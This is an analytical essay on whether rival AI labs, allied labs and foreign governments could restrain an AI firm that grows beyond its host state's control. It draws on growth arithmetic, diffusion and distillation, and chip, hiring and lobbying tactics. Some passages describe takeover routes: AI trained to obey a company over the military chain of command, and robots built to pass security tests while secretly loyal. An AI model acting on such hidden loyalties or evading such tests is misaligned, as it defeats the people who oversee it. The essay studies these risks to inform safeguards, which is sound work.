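# Rival labs and foreign governments as checks on a dominant AI firm

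## What does it mean for an AI firm to outgrow its state, and who outside could stop it?

Brandt and Segal, in *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, define frontier AI as AI that "pushes the leading edge of what current systems can do". A frontier AI firm is one that develops models at or near that edge. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the best-known examples. Their host state is the United States, because all three depend mainly on its law, territory and government.

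A company's host state can normally make it obey. Some researchers think AI could give one firm so much economic, technical or coercive power that its government could no longer compel it to do anything. Such a firm would have outgrown its host state. Any remaining restraints, called external checks, would have to come from competing developers or other governments. Whether they would work depends on whether these outsiders want to restrain the firm, what means they have, and how long they would take.

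Industry leaders discuss the possibility too. In October 2026 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, described three endgames for superintelligence (AI that surpasses people across all fields) to the company's staff, according to The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI*. In one, according to The News International's *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals* (2026), a lone developer builds self-improving AI, gains overwhelming economic power and uses it to "melt everyone else's GPUs", the chips that AI runs on. Altman called that ending terrible. The other two were an international inspectorate like the International Atomic Energy Agency and a merger of the main labs' research into a single consortium. He also reportedly told staff that OpenAI must not lose ground to competitors, and if every lab reasons that way, one may end up far ahead.

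### What a state holds over a company

A government controls a company through law, force, tax and territory. Courts can fine the company or break it up, and police and soldiers can enforce those rulings. The company has no force of its own to resist them, because the state holds what the sociologist Max Weber described as a monopoly over the legitimate use of force. The state also taxes the company's profits and controls the land where its offices, staff and data centres are located.

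*The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox* (Singh and Reuel, 2025) lists further ways in which AI firms are exposed. Data centres need so much electricity that a government can threaten to cut a firm off from the grid. The International Energy Agency expects their consumption to more than double, to about 945 terawatt-hours in 2030. A government can also restrict the firm's access to chips, ban exports of its products, or require outside safety tests before each release.

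The United States has recently tried some of this on Anthropic. In July 2025 the company became the first frontier developer allowed to run its models on classified government networks, on terms that ruled out fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, as Tsiphorah Fried recounts for the Hudson Institute. Early in 2026 the Pentagon asked for unrestricted lawful use, and Anthropic refused. The department threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence, and then labelled the company a supply chain risk. jhallard, in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, doubts that the Act could have applied. In June the government also briefly placed export controls on Anthropic's models. The host state clearly has legal powers it can use against a firm, but it is less free to use them when it relies on that firm.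 Adam Segal notes in *The AI Balance of Power* that the US military was using Anthropic's Claude in its operations in Iran at the time of the supply-chain designation.

A state's hold on a firm through law, tax and force could fail at each point. Law weakens when a firm moves faster than its regulators, keeps its models closed to inspection, or can credibly threaten to relocate. Tax can make a government dependent on AI companies, rather than give it leverage over them, once they supply most of its revenue. Force is harder for a firm to overcome, but Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, describes two ways it might. It could sell its AI to an army and police that come to rely on it entirely, having trained the AI to put the company's orders above the chain of command. Or it could keep its best systems to itself and have them develop advanced weapons. The first route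 could go unnoticed, since Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) warns that project leaders might build military robots that pass security tests while remaining secretly loyal to them.

A firm can outgrow its state without anything that looks like a rebellion. *Extreme power concentration*, an analysis from the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours, includes an invented story in which a company named Apex AI automates AI research in 2029. The US government, afraid of China, puts all American AI development under a council of officials and lab executives. Apex takes three of the council's nine seats and supplies its security systems, data analysis and AI advisers. When the president proposes blocking a merger that would give Apex control of 60 percent of the computing power behind US AI, economic models from the council's own systems forecast collapse, and the proposal is dropped. At the end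 of the story the government still exists and still has an army, but it can no longer decide against the company. Foreign governments then face the firm and the United States together, which is much worse for them than facing the firm alone.

As of December 2026, no AI firm has outgrown its state. According to figures from 80,000 Hours, no company earns even 1 percent of world output. The leading AI developers are also still matched closely enough that customers can switch between them.

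### Davidson's two steps

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, an organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, gives the most explicit account of how a company could get from there to being stronger than its state. His account is in an appendix to Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay that is mostly about countries and that he labels speculative throughout.

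The account begins with a firm gaining a monopoly on frontier AI through automated AI research, in which AI systems improve AI and each improvement speeds up the next. The first firm to automate this research may see a burst of progress before its rivals do. Cotra explains that a small head start could then matter a lot, because the capability gap widens even while the lead in calendar time stays the same. If progress ran ten times faster than before, a three-month lead would equal two and a half years of progress at the old pace.

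Such a burst would be temporary, so the firm would have to turn it into a lasting advantage. Davidson suggests it might buy most of the world's AI chips, using money from investors impressed by its demonstrations or the extra revenue per chip from its better algorithms. It might also lobby for favourable rules or sabotage competitors. Meanwhile, it would fight antitrust cases and try to make the government too reliant on its services to interfere. If all this worked, the firm would control nearly 100 percent of the world's cognitive labour, since AI would by then do far more thinking than people do.

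To produce more than half of world output, the firm needs physical capital, such as factories, machines, robots and power plants, as well as AI that can do cognitive work. On Davidson's account, it needs more of this capital than everyone else combined, and it needs it before a rival also automates AI research.

Buying them is hopeless. World output is about $100 trillion a year and the stock of capital is roughly four times output, which is where the notes to the Forethought essay get a figure of $400 trillion for the capital in everyone else's hands. A firm spending $1 trillion a year would never catch up. It would have to build capital that builds more of itself, such as robots that make robots. Suppose, generously, that the firm acquires $1 trillion of such capital and has nine months left before its monopoly on AI ends. If the stock doubles every month, then

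$1 trillion × 2⁹ = $512 trillion,

which is more than $400 trillion. The calculation holds the rest of the world still for those nine months, a fair simplification when the doubling is this fast.

The outcome depends on the doubling time. Davidson's own estimate for the period just after AI matches human abilities was about one year. At that rate, $1 trillion grows to only $1.7 trillion in nine months and takes more than eight years to pass $400 trillion, long after rivals would have caught up. Davidson concluded that a company could plausibly outgrow the world but probably would not, because it would have to gain a strong monopoly and very powerful self-replicating machines quickly, without any government stepping in.

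Davidson raised the estimate in a later note in the essay. A firm in the middle of a software intelligence explosion, a runaway improvement in AI algorithms that needs no new hardware, would have much better than human-level AI by the time its rivals reached human level. Davidson had first assumed that the firm's advantage would end at that point, because rivals would learn more about building things from their far larger stock of factories than the firm could from its own. But rivals would catch up only after the explosion ended, and until then the firm would have smarter systems and more time to experiment with robots.

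In the discussion under the LessWrong copy of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, Davidson described the version he now found most plausible, in which the company has a lead of about six months, around $250 billion of capital, and robots that double monthly at first and then faster. Doubling monthly for six months would turn $250 billion into $16 trillion, which is far too little. To pass $400 trillion in that time, the stock would have to double every seventeen days on average. Another participant had pointed out that acceleration also allows a slower start, so that in the original nine-month example the first doubling could take 2.4 months if the pace doubled with every three doublings. Davidson still bet against the company, but with less confidence than before.

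That seems about right as a reading of the arithmetic, which shows what would have to be true but offers little evidence that it will be. Nobody has built an industrial base that doubles in a month, and Davidson concedes that most economists do not expect human-level AI to speed up growth much. A newer set of guesses, in nonplus's Forethought newsletter post *Paths to extreme power concentration* (2026), supports the same conclusion for a different reason. The post puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future at about 23 percent, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and reliably does what its controllers intend. Routes led by the head of an AI company account for only about 8 percentage points of that, mainly because the company must first get past its own government, which can see what is happening and has the means to stop it.

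### Bigger than the world, and still not its master

Davidson's interest in this comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's idea of a decisive strategic advantage, which an actor has when its technology and other strengths are "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". People usually picture a military advantage, but Davidson suggests that an actor might achieve domination simply by growing faster than others, without attacking anybody.

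In an exchange that Davidson posted under the LessWrong copy of the essay, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace objected that greater wealth does not let a state dominate a nuclear-armed opponent. The US economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's and 1,000 times North Korea's, yet Washington can dominate neither, because each can threaten unbearable damage in return. Davidson accepted that the essay should have dealt with this, but answered that an economic lead that large would bring a technological lead, which would at some point allow the leader to disable its opponents' weapons. He may be right, but until then a nuclear-armed state can still refuse a firm that has outproduced it. Most states have no nuclear weapons and so lack this protection.

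A firm could also escape its own government's control well before it owned half the world's machines. In Cotra's version, dependence or a new weapon is enough. Waiting until the $400 trillion mark to intervene could therefore be too late.

### Who could act, and how fast

*On the Baker-Anthropic Conversation, Power Acquisition and Escape Velocity*, a 2026 post on the balance of power among AI companies, argues that a firm becomes unstoppable if it reaches a self-sustaining level of power before the actors it threatens can recognise the danger, coordinate, and respond. The same firm would probably fail if it grew over ten years, because its opponents would have time to settle their disputes.

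Davidson's example shows how little time outsiders could have to respond. Five months in, the firm owns $32 trillion of capital, or 8 percent of what everyone else has. That is alarming, but a finance ministry might still dispute the figures. At seven months the share is 32 percent, and by nine the firm owns more than the rest of the world combined. A coalition that took six months to agree on the problem would have three months left to act. If the firm's capital doubled every year instead of every month, the same coalition could hold summits, rewrite treaties and still have years left.

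Outsiders could act in six ways.

| Way of acting | Who could do it | What it works on |
|---|---|---|
| Catch up | Rival developers, chiefly American and Chinese, and the states that fund them | The monopoly on frontier AI |
| Regulate | Governments with markets the firm wants, above all the European Union | Sales and conduct abroad |
| Deny inputs | States home to scarce suppliers, such as the Netherlands and Taiwan for chipmaking | Computing power, and later machines |
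| Press the host government | Allies, trading partners and rival great powers | The host state's willingness to use its own levers |
| Threaten sabotage | States with strong cyber or military forces, such as China | Data centres and training runs |
| Cooperate with the firm | Any government with land, energy, money or customers to offer | The terms on which the firm expands |

Several of these rest with middle powers, states with real economic or military weight that are neither the United States nor China. Segal counts the European Union, the Gulf states, India, Japan and South Korea among those with AI ambitions. They are far behind in computing capacity. In May 2025 the United States had about 75 percent of the world's AI computing capacity and China had 15 percent. But middle powers have a good share of the world's land and industry. Davidson expects that if several AI companies compete,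 much of the new manufacturing will happen in places like Germany, where the factories and workers already are. Even a single dominant firm could hardly acquire most of the world's capital inside one country's borders, and other governments would control the territory where it built mines and robot factories abroad.

Unlike the other options, pressing the host government works only while that government can still command the firm. Cooperation has mixed effects, because a state that offers land and power may win a say in how the firm behaves but also speeds up the doubling.

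Catching up with the firm would remove the problem. This relies on diffusion, the spread of a technique from its inventor to others by publication, copying, hiring, purchase or theft. Davidson thinks diffusion is the best reason to doubt that a whole country could outgrow the world, because the country's businesses will sell its secrets abroad in individually profitable deals. A single company can refuse such deals, but it still needs income to buy raw materials and machines. If it sells access to its AI, rivals can train their own models on the output.

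If frontier AI spreads widely, the result is multipolarity, in which several actors hold comparable power. Experts disagree about whether it will spread. In *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, Brandt and Segal report on their survey of members of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, and of partner institutes abroad. The survey ran between April and June 2026 and received 362 responses, mostly from North America. Asked about 2035, 46 percent of respondents expected frontier AI to stay concentrated and 54 percent expected it to spread to dozens of states and other actors, with few answers in between. The scale defined "concentrated" as two or three developers and had no option for a single developer. Even so, 75 percent of respondents thought nonstate actors would gain leverage over the state.

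## Could rival labs catch up before a lead becomes permanent?

Rival labs could restrain a dominant AI firm without meaning to. They try to catch up because better models earn money, and when one succeeds, the firm loses its monopoly on frontier AI. For the past couple of years, the top labs have stayed within a few months of each other. But once a lab automates its own research, a lead of a few months could give it a much larger advantage than it would now.

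### From a lead in time to a lead in capability

If automation makes research ten times faster, a lab that automates three months before its rival will be ahead by thirty months of progress at the old pace when the rival automates. If the rival then follows the leader's path exactly, three months late, the gap always equals the progress the leader made in the last three months. The gap therefore stays the same if the leader's pace holds, grows if it rises and shrinks if it falls. The table gives the gap in months of progress at the old pace, counting from the day the leader automates.

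| Leader's pace after the first three months | Month 3 | Month 6 | Month 9 | Month 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at ten times the old pace | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Doubles every three months | 30 | 60 | 120 | 240 |
| Halves every three months | 30 | 15 | 7.5 | 3.75 |

The bottom row shows diminishing returns, where the difficulty of finding improvements grows faster than the AI researchers' ability to find them. The follower has nearly caught up after a year, although it never moved faster than the leader did at the same stage. If the pace instead keeps doubling, the follower falls further behind in capability while staying exactly three months behind on the calendar.

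The lead can be dangerous even with diminishing returns. Even in the bottom row, the leader spends about six months with systems more than a year ahead, measured at the old pace of progress. A firm could use that time to buy up chips or weaken its rivals, and so prevent them from following the same path at all.

In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the American research organisation RAND, Sytsma (2026) modelled when a head start fades and when it grows. The model has two economies rather than two firms, and tracks the gaps between them in AI quality, AI adoption and hardware. Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations, giving the leader a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months and drawing most of the other settings at random.

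The two economies converged in about a fifth of the runs, however long the head start was. A longer head start mainly made extreme outcomes more common. When capital could adjust quickly, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within twenty years in 46 percent of runs with a three-month head start and 62 percent of runs with a two-year one. In nearly all of these extreme runs, AI progress was self-reinforcing.

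A leader could also pull away without self-improving AI. If hardware is plentiful, this happens in Sytsma's model when

β × ρ > d × s.

β is how strongly wide use improves the AI, ρ is how strongly better AI widens its use, d is the rate at which diffusion closes the technology gap, and s is the rate at which the gap in use closes as the market fills up. If d is 0.15 a year and s is 0.2, the product of d and s is 0.03, so values of 0.2 for both β and ρ would be enough. Yet only two of the 4,000 runs reached the hundredfold gap through this loop alone, because hardware usually ran short first. Another 80 reached it because the leader kept reinvesting its income in hardware.

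These shares are not probabilities, because Sytsma drew the setting for self-reinforcing progress evenly from a range in which more than 60 percent of the values make the technology gap widen by itself. Even the fastest diffusion in that range takes over two years to halve a gap, which looks slow compared with how quickly AI labs have copied one another recently. The result about timing seems more robust. When followers responded only after the leader's income had reached five times theirs, even strong limits on the leader's technology and hardware prevented the hundredfold gap in only 12 percent of the runs with self-reinforcing AI.

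### Needing the leader for defence

A temporary lead could have lasting effects if everyone came to need the leader's systems for their own protection. Cotra argues on the blog Planned Obsolescence that people will increasingly need AI to defend themselves against AI. Software developers already need it to find and patch security holes as fast as other people's AI can discover them. Auditors may need it to spot fraud committed by AI, and armies may need it to defend against other armies' AI.

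As long as several labs sell comparable systems, a government can buy from more than one and use each to check the others. If one lab pulls far ahead, its rivals' systems may be useless against the leader's. People might then have to "rely entirely on Claude to protect ourselves from Claude", as Cotra puts it.

If the leading lab sells its best model widely, attackers will have it too, and defenders will have to buy it to keep up. If it keeps the model to itself, the second-best systems may still be good enough against everyone else, but nobody will be able to buy protection against the leader. A rival that caught up a year later might not end defenders' dependence on the leader, since an army that had rebuilt itself around one company's AI could not quickly replace it.

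Cotra suggests requiring companies to sell any model they use internally and to train their models to obey the law rather than the company, with a third party verifying compliance. The first rule would directly help rivals, because they could use the leader's best systems in their own research. Cotra is less keen on trying to keep several companies evenly matched, which she considers hard to engineer and likely to leave less time for safety work. Both of her proposed rules would have to be in place before a firm became too powerful for its host government to enforce them.

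### How far behind the followers are

At the end of 2026 no lab has a lead like the one in Cotra's argument. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into a single scale for comparing models over time. Epoch's newsletter of 11 November gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released two days earlier, a record score of 174, five points above the previous best, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The top score had been rising by about 14 points a year, so this lead was equal to roughly four months of progress. But by 17 November OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied with Fable 5.2, and *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) lists the two together at the top of the index.

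The ranking of labs also depends on the test. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) places GPT-6.2 Astra first on a 206-task benchmark of commercially valuable work but rates it poor at software engineering. Artificial Analysis (2026) ranks OpenAI second on its index. Earlier in the autumn, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) scored GPT-6 Astra at 164 on software engineering and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 at 167. Lee's overall score for GPT-6 Astra was 166, three points below its score in Epoch's newsletter, so gaps this small mean little. But software engineering is a large part of AI research, so a lab that was slightly behind overall but ahead in software engineering could still be the first to automate AI research.

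Developers of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, are further back. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures each model's lag as the number of days since a publicly available proprietary model first reached the same score on a common index. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177. The major open-weight releases that Raschka lists since 2024 were between 64 and 175 days behind when they came out, with no obvious trend.

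A steady lag in days can hide a growing gap in capability. By Raschka's measure, Kimi K3.1 Pro is about three months ahead of Ergo and about three months behind the frontier. But its score of 337 is 14 points above Ergo's 323 and 31 points below Claude Fable 5.2's 368. Accelerating progress would produce this pattern, but two gaps are too few to prove that progress is accelerating, and a point may not represent the same gain in capability everywhere on the scale.

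Other measures give different lags. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the leading open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, six to seven months behind closed models on cybersecurity. A Mozilla report, covered in Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, puts China's open-weight models about four months behind, while Transformer's *The many contradictions of Jensen Huang* puts China about seven months behind. Some of the spread comes from the choice of tests. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) warns against using one set of benchmarks to measure models from different years, because each benchmark belongs to a particular era.

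All these figures cover models the public can use. Raschka points out that labs may have reached the same scores earlier in private, and the models a lab uses internally are the ones that would speed up its research.

Transformer attributes the American lead largely to computing power, of which the United States has about ten times as much as China. It is harder to tell how that power is divided among American firms, because labs can use chips they don't own. According to Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*, Elon Musk's xAI rents its Colossus cluster to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month. A competitor that stops trying to build frontier models can therefore end up supplying the leader with computing power.

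### How followers learn from a leader

Followers have stayed this close partly because leaders cannot sell AI without revealing something about it. Rivals learn what is possible from a new product and get hints about how to do it from published results. Davidson guesses that OpenAI spread more knowledge by selling and writing about o1, an early model trained to reason at length, than spies and hackers did through theft.

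Rivals can also train on the leader's outputs, a technique called distillation. Just Security explains that developers train a "student" model to copy the behaviour of a "teacher", which costs less than training from scratch. Many uses of distillation are legitimate, but the campaigns that came to light in February 2026 relied on fraudulent accounts and ways around the labs' defences. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) notes that distillation bypasses the security around a model's weights, since the copier needs only the model's answers. Anthropic and OpenAI have both documented large-scale distillation by named Chinese organisations. It is difficult for outsiders to measure how much the copiers gained.

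Labs also learn from rivals by hiring their researchers. Leicht calls this "basically somewhat legal industrial espionage", because the researchers bring working methods that their old employers never published. He expects such hiring to become less useful as labs divide their staff into closed teams and leave more of the work to AI.

Copying also gets cheaper with time. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026), another RAND report, uses an economic framework in which each actor compares what an AI capability is worth to it with the cost of acquiring it. Better hardware, more efficient algorithms and spreading knowledge lower that cost, so more actors choose to acquire the capability. A government that wants to keep it scarce has to hold back a growing number of them, and may eventually be unable to sustain the effort.

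Export controls and limits on cloud computing make capabilities more expensive to acquire, but this only delays buyers. If the cost of reproducing a capability halved every year, for example, a control that made it four times as expensive would delay each buyer by two years. Sytsma is concerned with keeping dangerous capabilities from untrustworthy actors, but falling costs would help a respectable rival lab just as much. However, they would help it reproduce what the leader has already shown, and the leader may have advanced well beyond that by then.

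A rival lab can hurt the leader without matching its best models. Cloutier and colleagues report that open-weight models such as GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can now do many of the coding tasks that Anthropic earns revenue from. If customers decide that a cheaper model is good enough, the leader has less money for chips. This pressure would weaken if the leader's AI became so much better that no other model could do the same work.

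### Whether copying could keep pace

Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the AI 2027 scenario, doubts that diffusion would help rivals much during an intelligence explosion. He argued in an exchange with Davidson that people leak, spy and copy at human speed. If the leader progressed a hundred times faster than normal while its rivals still took months to reverse-engineer a new product, the product would be obsolete before they had copied it.

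Kokotajlo also expects leaks to stop. Once AIs do the secret work, no human employees know the secrets, so rivals have nobody to hire or bribe. A lab could more easily stop its AIs from leaking than an industry can stop its people. Its lead would also help it defend against hackers.

Davidson replied that copying should speed up along with inventing, since followers would have AI of their own and would start with clues. Kokotajlo agreed that this could be true for followers with equally good AI, but did not expect them to have it. On AI 2027's assumptions, when the leader is progressing at a hundred times the normal speed, a project six months behind still has AI that is worse at research than the best humans.

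Davidson accepted that copying might then be too slow, but pointed out that followers would get roughly equal AI once the explosion ended. If factories and power plants took many more years to transform, followers would have time to catch up. Kokotajlo thinks the leader's industry would grow too quickly for that and could make up more than half of the world economy before they did. The dispute again depends on how fast machines can build more machines.

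Kokotajlo seems right that distant followers would lose most of what they now learn from the leader. The argument is weaker for a lab only days behind, because its own AI would be nearly as good at copying as the leader's is at inventing. Even that lab would face a wide gap for a while, because if progress ran at a hundred times the normal speed, a one-week lead would be worth almost two years of ordinary progress. The labs closest to the leader are also American, so they are subject to the same government whose control the leader might outgrow. The nearest foreign labs are Chinese and, on most measures, three to seven months behind.

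### An allied lab

Governments that do not want to depend on American or Chinese companies could build a frontier lab together. The Oxford Martin School's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* estimates that Europe and other mid-sized economies could probably produce frontier models within a few years by pooling their existing, planned and readily available computing power. Keeping up as the frontier advanced would probably take much more investment.

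Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, estimated in June 2026 that the whole project would cost about $500 billion over four years. The estimate came after the US government's export controls had cut off access to Anthropic's Fable 5.

| Item | Cost in billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| About 3 million advanced Nvidia chips, in data centres drawing 5–6 gigawatts | 275–300 |
| Compensation for voters, regions and industries that the project would upset | 80 |
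| Staff, including seven founders, 150 senior researchers and 3,000 others | 65 |
| Rented chips and government supercomputers until the data centres open | 25 |
| Purchase of existing AI companies | 25 |
| Energy and improvements to the grid | 13 |
| Use of foreign AI agents for coding | 3 |

The items add up to between $486 billion and $511 billion, or about $125 billion a year. Leicht says that he is no expert on chips and that the figures may be far off but are probably of the right order of magnitude. By comparison, Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* expects five American technology companies to spend more than $700 billion on capital projects in 2026. Leicht considers that comparison misleading, because those companies need most of their chips to serve billions of users, while a new lab could concentrate on research.

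Funding the lab may be easier than supplying it and keeping its members together. It would need American chips, and Washington could refuse to export them, so the lab's members would have to threaten to withhold supplies that American chipmakers need. It would also need American coding agents until it built its own, and Anthropic already limits the use of its most advanced models for developing rival ones. The United States could offer individual members data centres or exemptions from export controls if they left. Leicht doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea would reliably join, and suggests starting with the European Union, Canada and Australia. He proposes that members commit money and equipment that they could not take back.

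Leicht thinks a cheaper lab a few months behind the frontier would not solve the problem. As long as American companies sell their best models abroad, other countries are better off buying those. If the companies stop, the follower can no longer study or distil frontier models, and having a second-best model would help little. He told 80,000 Hours that whoever controls the frontier might realistically have a lead closer to twelve months than four.

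This argument may undervalue a follower as a check on a single firm. A cheap alternative would still take some of the firm's customers while the gap was small, and Leicht grants that Chinese open-weight models have slightly reduced American developers' leverage. The follower would be a much weaker check once the gap had widened.

Leicht does not expect any of this to happen, because governments would be risking their finances on a technical bet they still consider speculative. He told 80,000 Hours that probably no treasury would happily pay its share at present. If the project went ahead and went well, he thinks it might release a frontier model within about two years of launching. A leader that had automated its research could open a gap of thirty months' progress in three months. The allies would therefore have to start years before any firm pulled far ahead, when the leading labs were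 still close together and the expense was hardest to justify.

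## How could a leading firm weaken its rivals?

A leading firm can slow its rivals down as well as move faster itself. It can take the chips, staff and customers they need, deny them its technology, and use its influence in government against them. Labs already do some of this as part of normal business. Other moves would need a much bigger lead than any lab has, and there are arguments that they could work but no real examples.

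Even without such tactics, the number of frontier developers may fall. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* gives three reasons. First, the cost of developing a frontier model rises about 2.5-fold a year, so fewer organisations can afford it. Second, the first lab to automate its research could leave the others behind. Davidson, one of the report's authors, sees a 40 percent chance that after such automation, better software alone would deliver three years' worth of progress in four months. Third, a government worried about theft might merge the country's projects into one. A firm that got ahead could then protect its lead, and the report suggests it might even sabotage competitors.

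Forethought also lists reasons to expect more developers, but considers them weaker. The computing power needed to reach a given level of performance falls threefold a year, so poorer labs can often reproduce frontier capabilities one to two years later. Only four groups trained the most expensive models between 2000 and 2020, and more than twenty have done so since. The close race at the end of 2026 suggests that these forces are stronger than Forethought judged in April 2025.

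### Buying up the chips

A leading firm could leave its rivals with less computing capacity by signing long contracts for it. Labs need chips to run experiments, train models and serve customers, and new data centres take years to build. A leader with better algorithms can also outbid rivals because it earns more from each chip. If an hour on one chip earns the leader $6 and a rival $3, the leader can offer $4 and still make a profit, while the rival would lose money by matching the bid.

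Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* that Anthropic's prospectus commits it to spending at least $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033 and $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, however much of the capacity it uses. Together, the two commitments average roughly $28 billion a year. OpenAI has promised Amazon $100 billion over eight years, according to Neowin's *OpenAI signs a $50 billion deal with Amazon*.

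These deals look like attempts to meet demand, and neither lab is close to cornering the market. Anthropic's $28 billion a year equals about 4 percent of the $700 billion that five American technology companies were expected to spend on capital projects in 2026, although the comparison is rough because it sets rent against construction. Cloud companies also have good reason to keep several customers, since a supplier with only one buyer has little bargaining power. A lab that commits to paying for capacity regardless of use could go bankrupt if its sales disappoint.

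Some contracts are also easy to leave. Anthropic's lease of the Colossus 1 data centre from Musk's company runs until May 2029, but either side can end it on 90 days' notice, according to Your AI Reference (2026). Musk's company, a competitor, could take back one of Anthropic's main sources of computing power within about three months.

### Taking a rival's people

A rich leading firm can hire away the people a rival needs, although hiring also spreads the leader's methods to its followers. In June 2025 Meta paid about $14.3 billion for 49 percent of Scale AI, which prepared training data for several labs, and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang. OpenAI and Google then cut back their work with Scale because a competitor now owned nearly half of it. A month later OpenAI's plan to buy the coding start-up Windsurf collapsed. Google promptly hired Windsurf's chief executive and some of its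 researchers, and paid $2.4 billion to license its technology.

These cases show that money can break up a team within days. They don't show that the tactic favours leaders. Meta was spending heavily because it had fallen behind. Researchers can also leave again, and California, where most top American labs are based, does not enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. If AI systems take over most research, a rival's staff will matter less than its chips.

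### Refusing access

Many software companies build their products on another company's model, and the supplier can cut off their access if it starts to see them as competitors. In June 2025, amid reports that OpenAI would buy Windsurf, Anthropic cut off most of Windsurf's direct access to Claude. In August it cut off OpenAI too, saying that OpenAI's staff had broken Anthropic's terms of service. Both labs' terms forbid customers from using a model's outputs to develop competing models.

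Such bans do limited harm while several labs sell comparable models. OpenAI lost access to a useful coding tool, but it had its own. A ban would hurt far more if the leader's AI could do most of the work of AI research and no other model could, because a rival without access would be like a lab without researchers. Bans are also hard to enforce, as the distillation campaigns through fraudulent accounts showed.

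The leader could go further and refuse to sell its best model to anyone. *The week that changed AI* (Nolan, 2026) recounts that Anthropic said its Mythos-class models were too good at hacking to release to the public. Anthropic gave selected companies access and in June 2026 released Fable 5, a version with added safeguards. The danger was a serious reason to hold the models back, but doing so also let Anthropic use models that most competitors could not study. Outsiders cannot tell whether that advantage influenced the decision. *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (Konwinski, 2026) accepts that the dangers are real but objects to a handful of companies deciding who can work at the frontier. It proposes a research commons with enough resources to compete.

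Companies have withheld inventions for commercial reasons before. *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition* (Corrigan, 2025) describes how AT&T, the American telephone monopoly, invented the answering machine, the fibre-optic cable and the speakerphone but kept them off the market for fear of undermining its own business. AT&T could wait because its customers had no other supplier. A lab that withholds its best model today loses sales to competitors whose models are nearly as good. Withholding would make more commercial sense once the lab had a wide lead, or once using the model for research was worth more than selling it.

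### Winning over the government

A firm can also lobby for rules that its rivals cannot afford to follow. If safety testing costs $100 million a year, it would take 1 percent of the revenue of a lab that earns $10 billion, but all the revenue of a lab that earns $100 million. Forethought suggests that national security could be a plausible excuse for restricting other projects, particularly during a war.

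David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, accused Anthropic of something like this in October 2025, after the company had backed SB 53, a California law on AI safety. The law is a poor example of the tactic because its heaviest duties apply only to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so it burdens the leaders more than start-ups. A rule that only one lab could meet would also face opposition from Google, Microsoft and Meta, which have many lobbyists.

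If lobbying fails, the economy's dependence on the firm's services might still protect the firm. Davidson suggests it could warn officials that disrupting those services would cause severe economic harm. A government that believed this might drop an antitrust case or let the firm buy a competitor. So far, relying on a lab has not stopped the US government from acting against it, as Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon showed.

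Forethought recommends that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. This is sensible, but governments have to do it while several suppliers are good enough.

### Owners, suppliers and competitors

The cloud companies that compete with AI labs also own parts of them. Amazon and Google together hold 28 percent of Anthropic, sell it computing power, and take a fee when customers buy Claude through their clouds. They also sell their own models, Nova and Gemini. Microsoft has an interest of about 25 percent in OpenAI, according to its annual report for the year to June 2026. Amazon owns roughly 5 percent of OpenAI, according to a Financial Times report cited in Insider Monkey's *Amazon (AMZN) Paid $50 Billion for OpenAI*. *Anthropic IPO Preview* lists an investment of up to $5 billion and a $30 billion cloud contract among Microsoft's ties to Anthropic.

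| Investor | Lab | Investment | Business between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Anthropic | 14.6%, without votes | At least $110 billion of computing by April 2036 |
| Google | Anthropic | 13.4%, without votes | At least $121.3 billion of computing by July 2033 |
| Microsoft | OpenAI | About 25% | $24.1 billion of revenue for Microsoft in the year to June 2026 |
| Amazon | OpenAI | About 5% | $100 billion of cloud services over eight years |
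| Microsoft | Anthropic | Up to $5 billion committed in 2025, plus shares bought at the stock market listing | $30 billion of cloud services |

*Increasingly, Big Tech Owns Big AI* (Siegler, 2026) describes the cloud companies' stakes in AI labs as hedges in case the companies' own AI work fails. Amazon has invested in both of the leading independent labs, so it stands to gain whichever of them wins.

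The owners have little formal power over Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by the seven founders controls 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters, and a trust whose members have no financial interest in the firm can choose a majority of the directors. Amazon also holds notes that could raise its stake to 23.6 percent if it converted them all, but the added shares would carry no votes.

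The owners have power over Anthropic mainly because they sell it computing and resell its models. Cloud marketplaces brought in about 44 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, up from 11 percent in 2023. Anthropic warns investors that the cloud companies could put their own computing needs, or those of competitors they have invested in, ahead of Anthropic's. The cloud companies can also see Anthropic's prices and might use what they learn about its operations to improve their own products.

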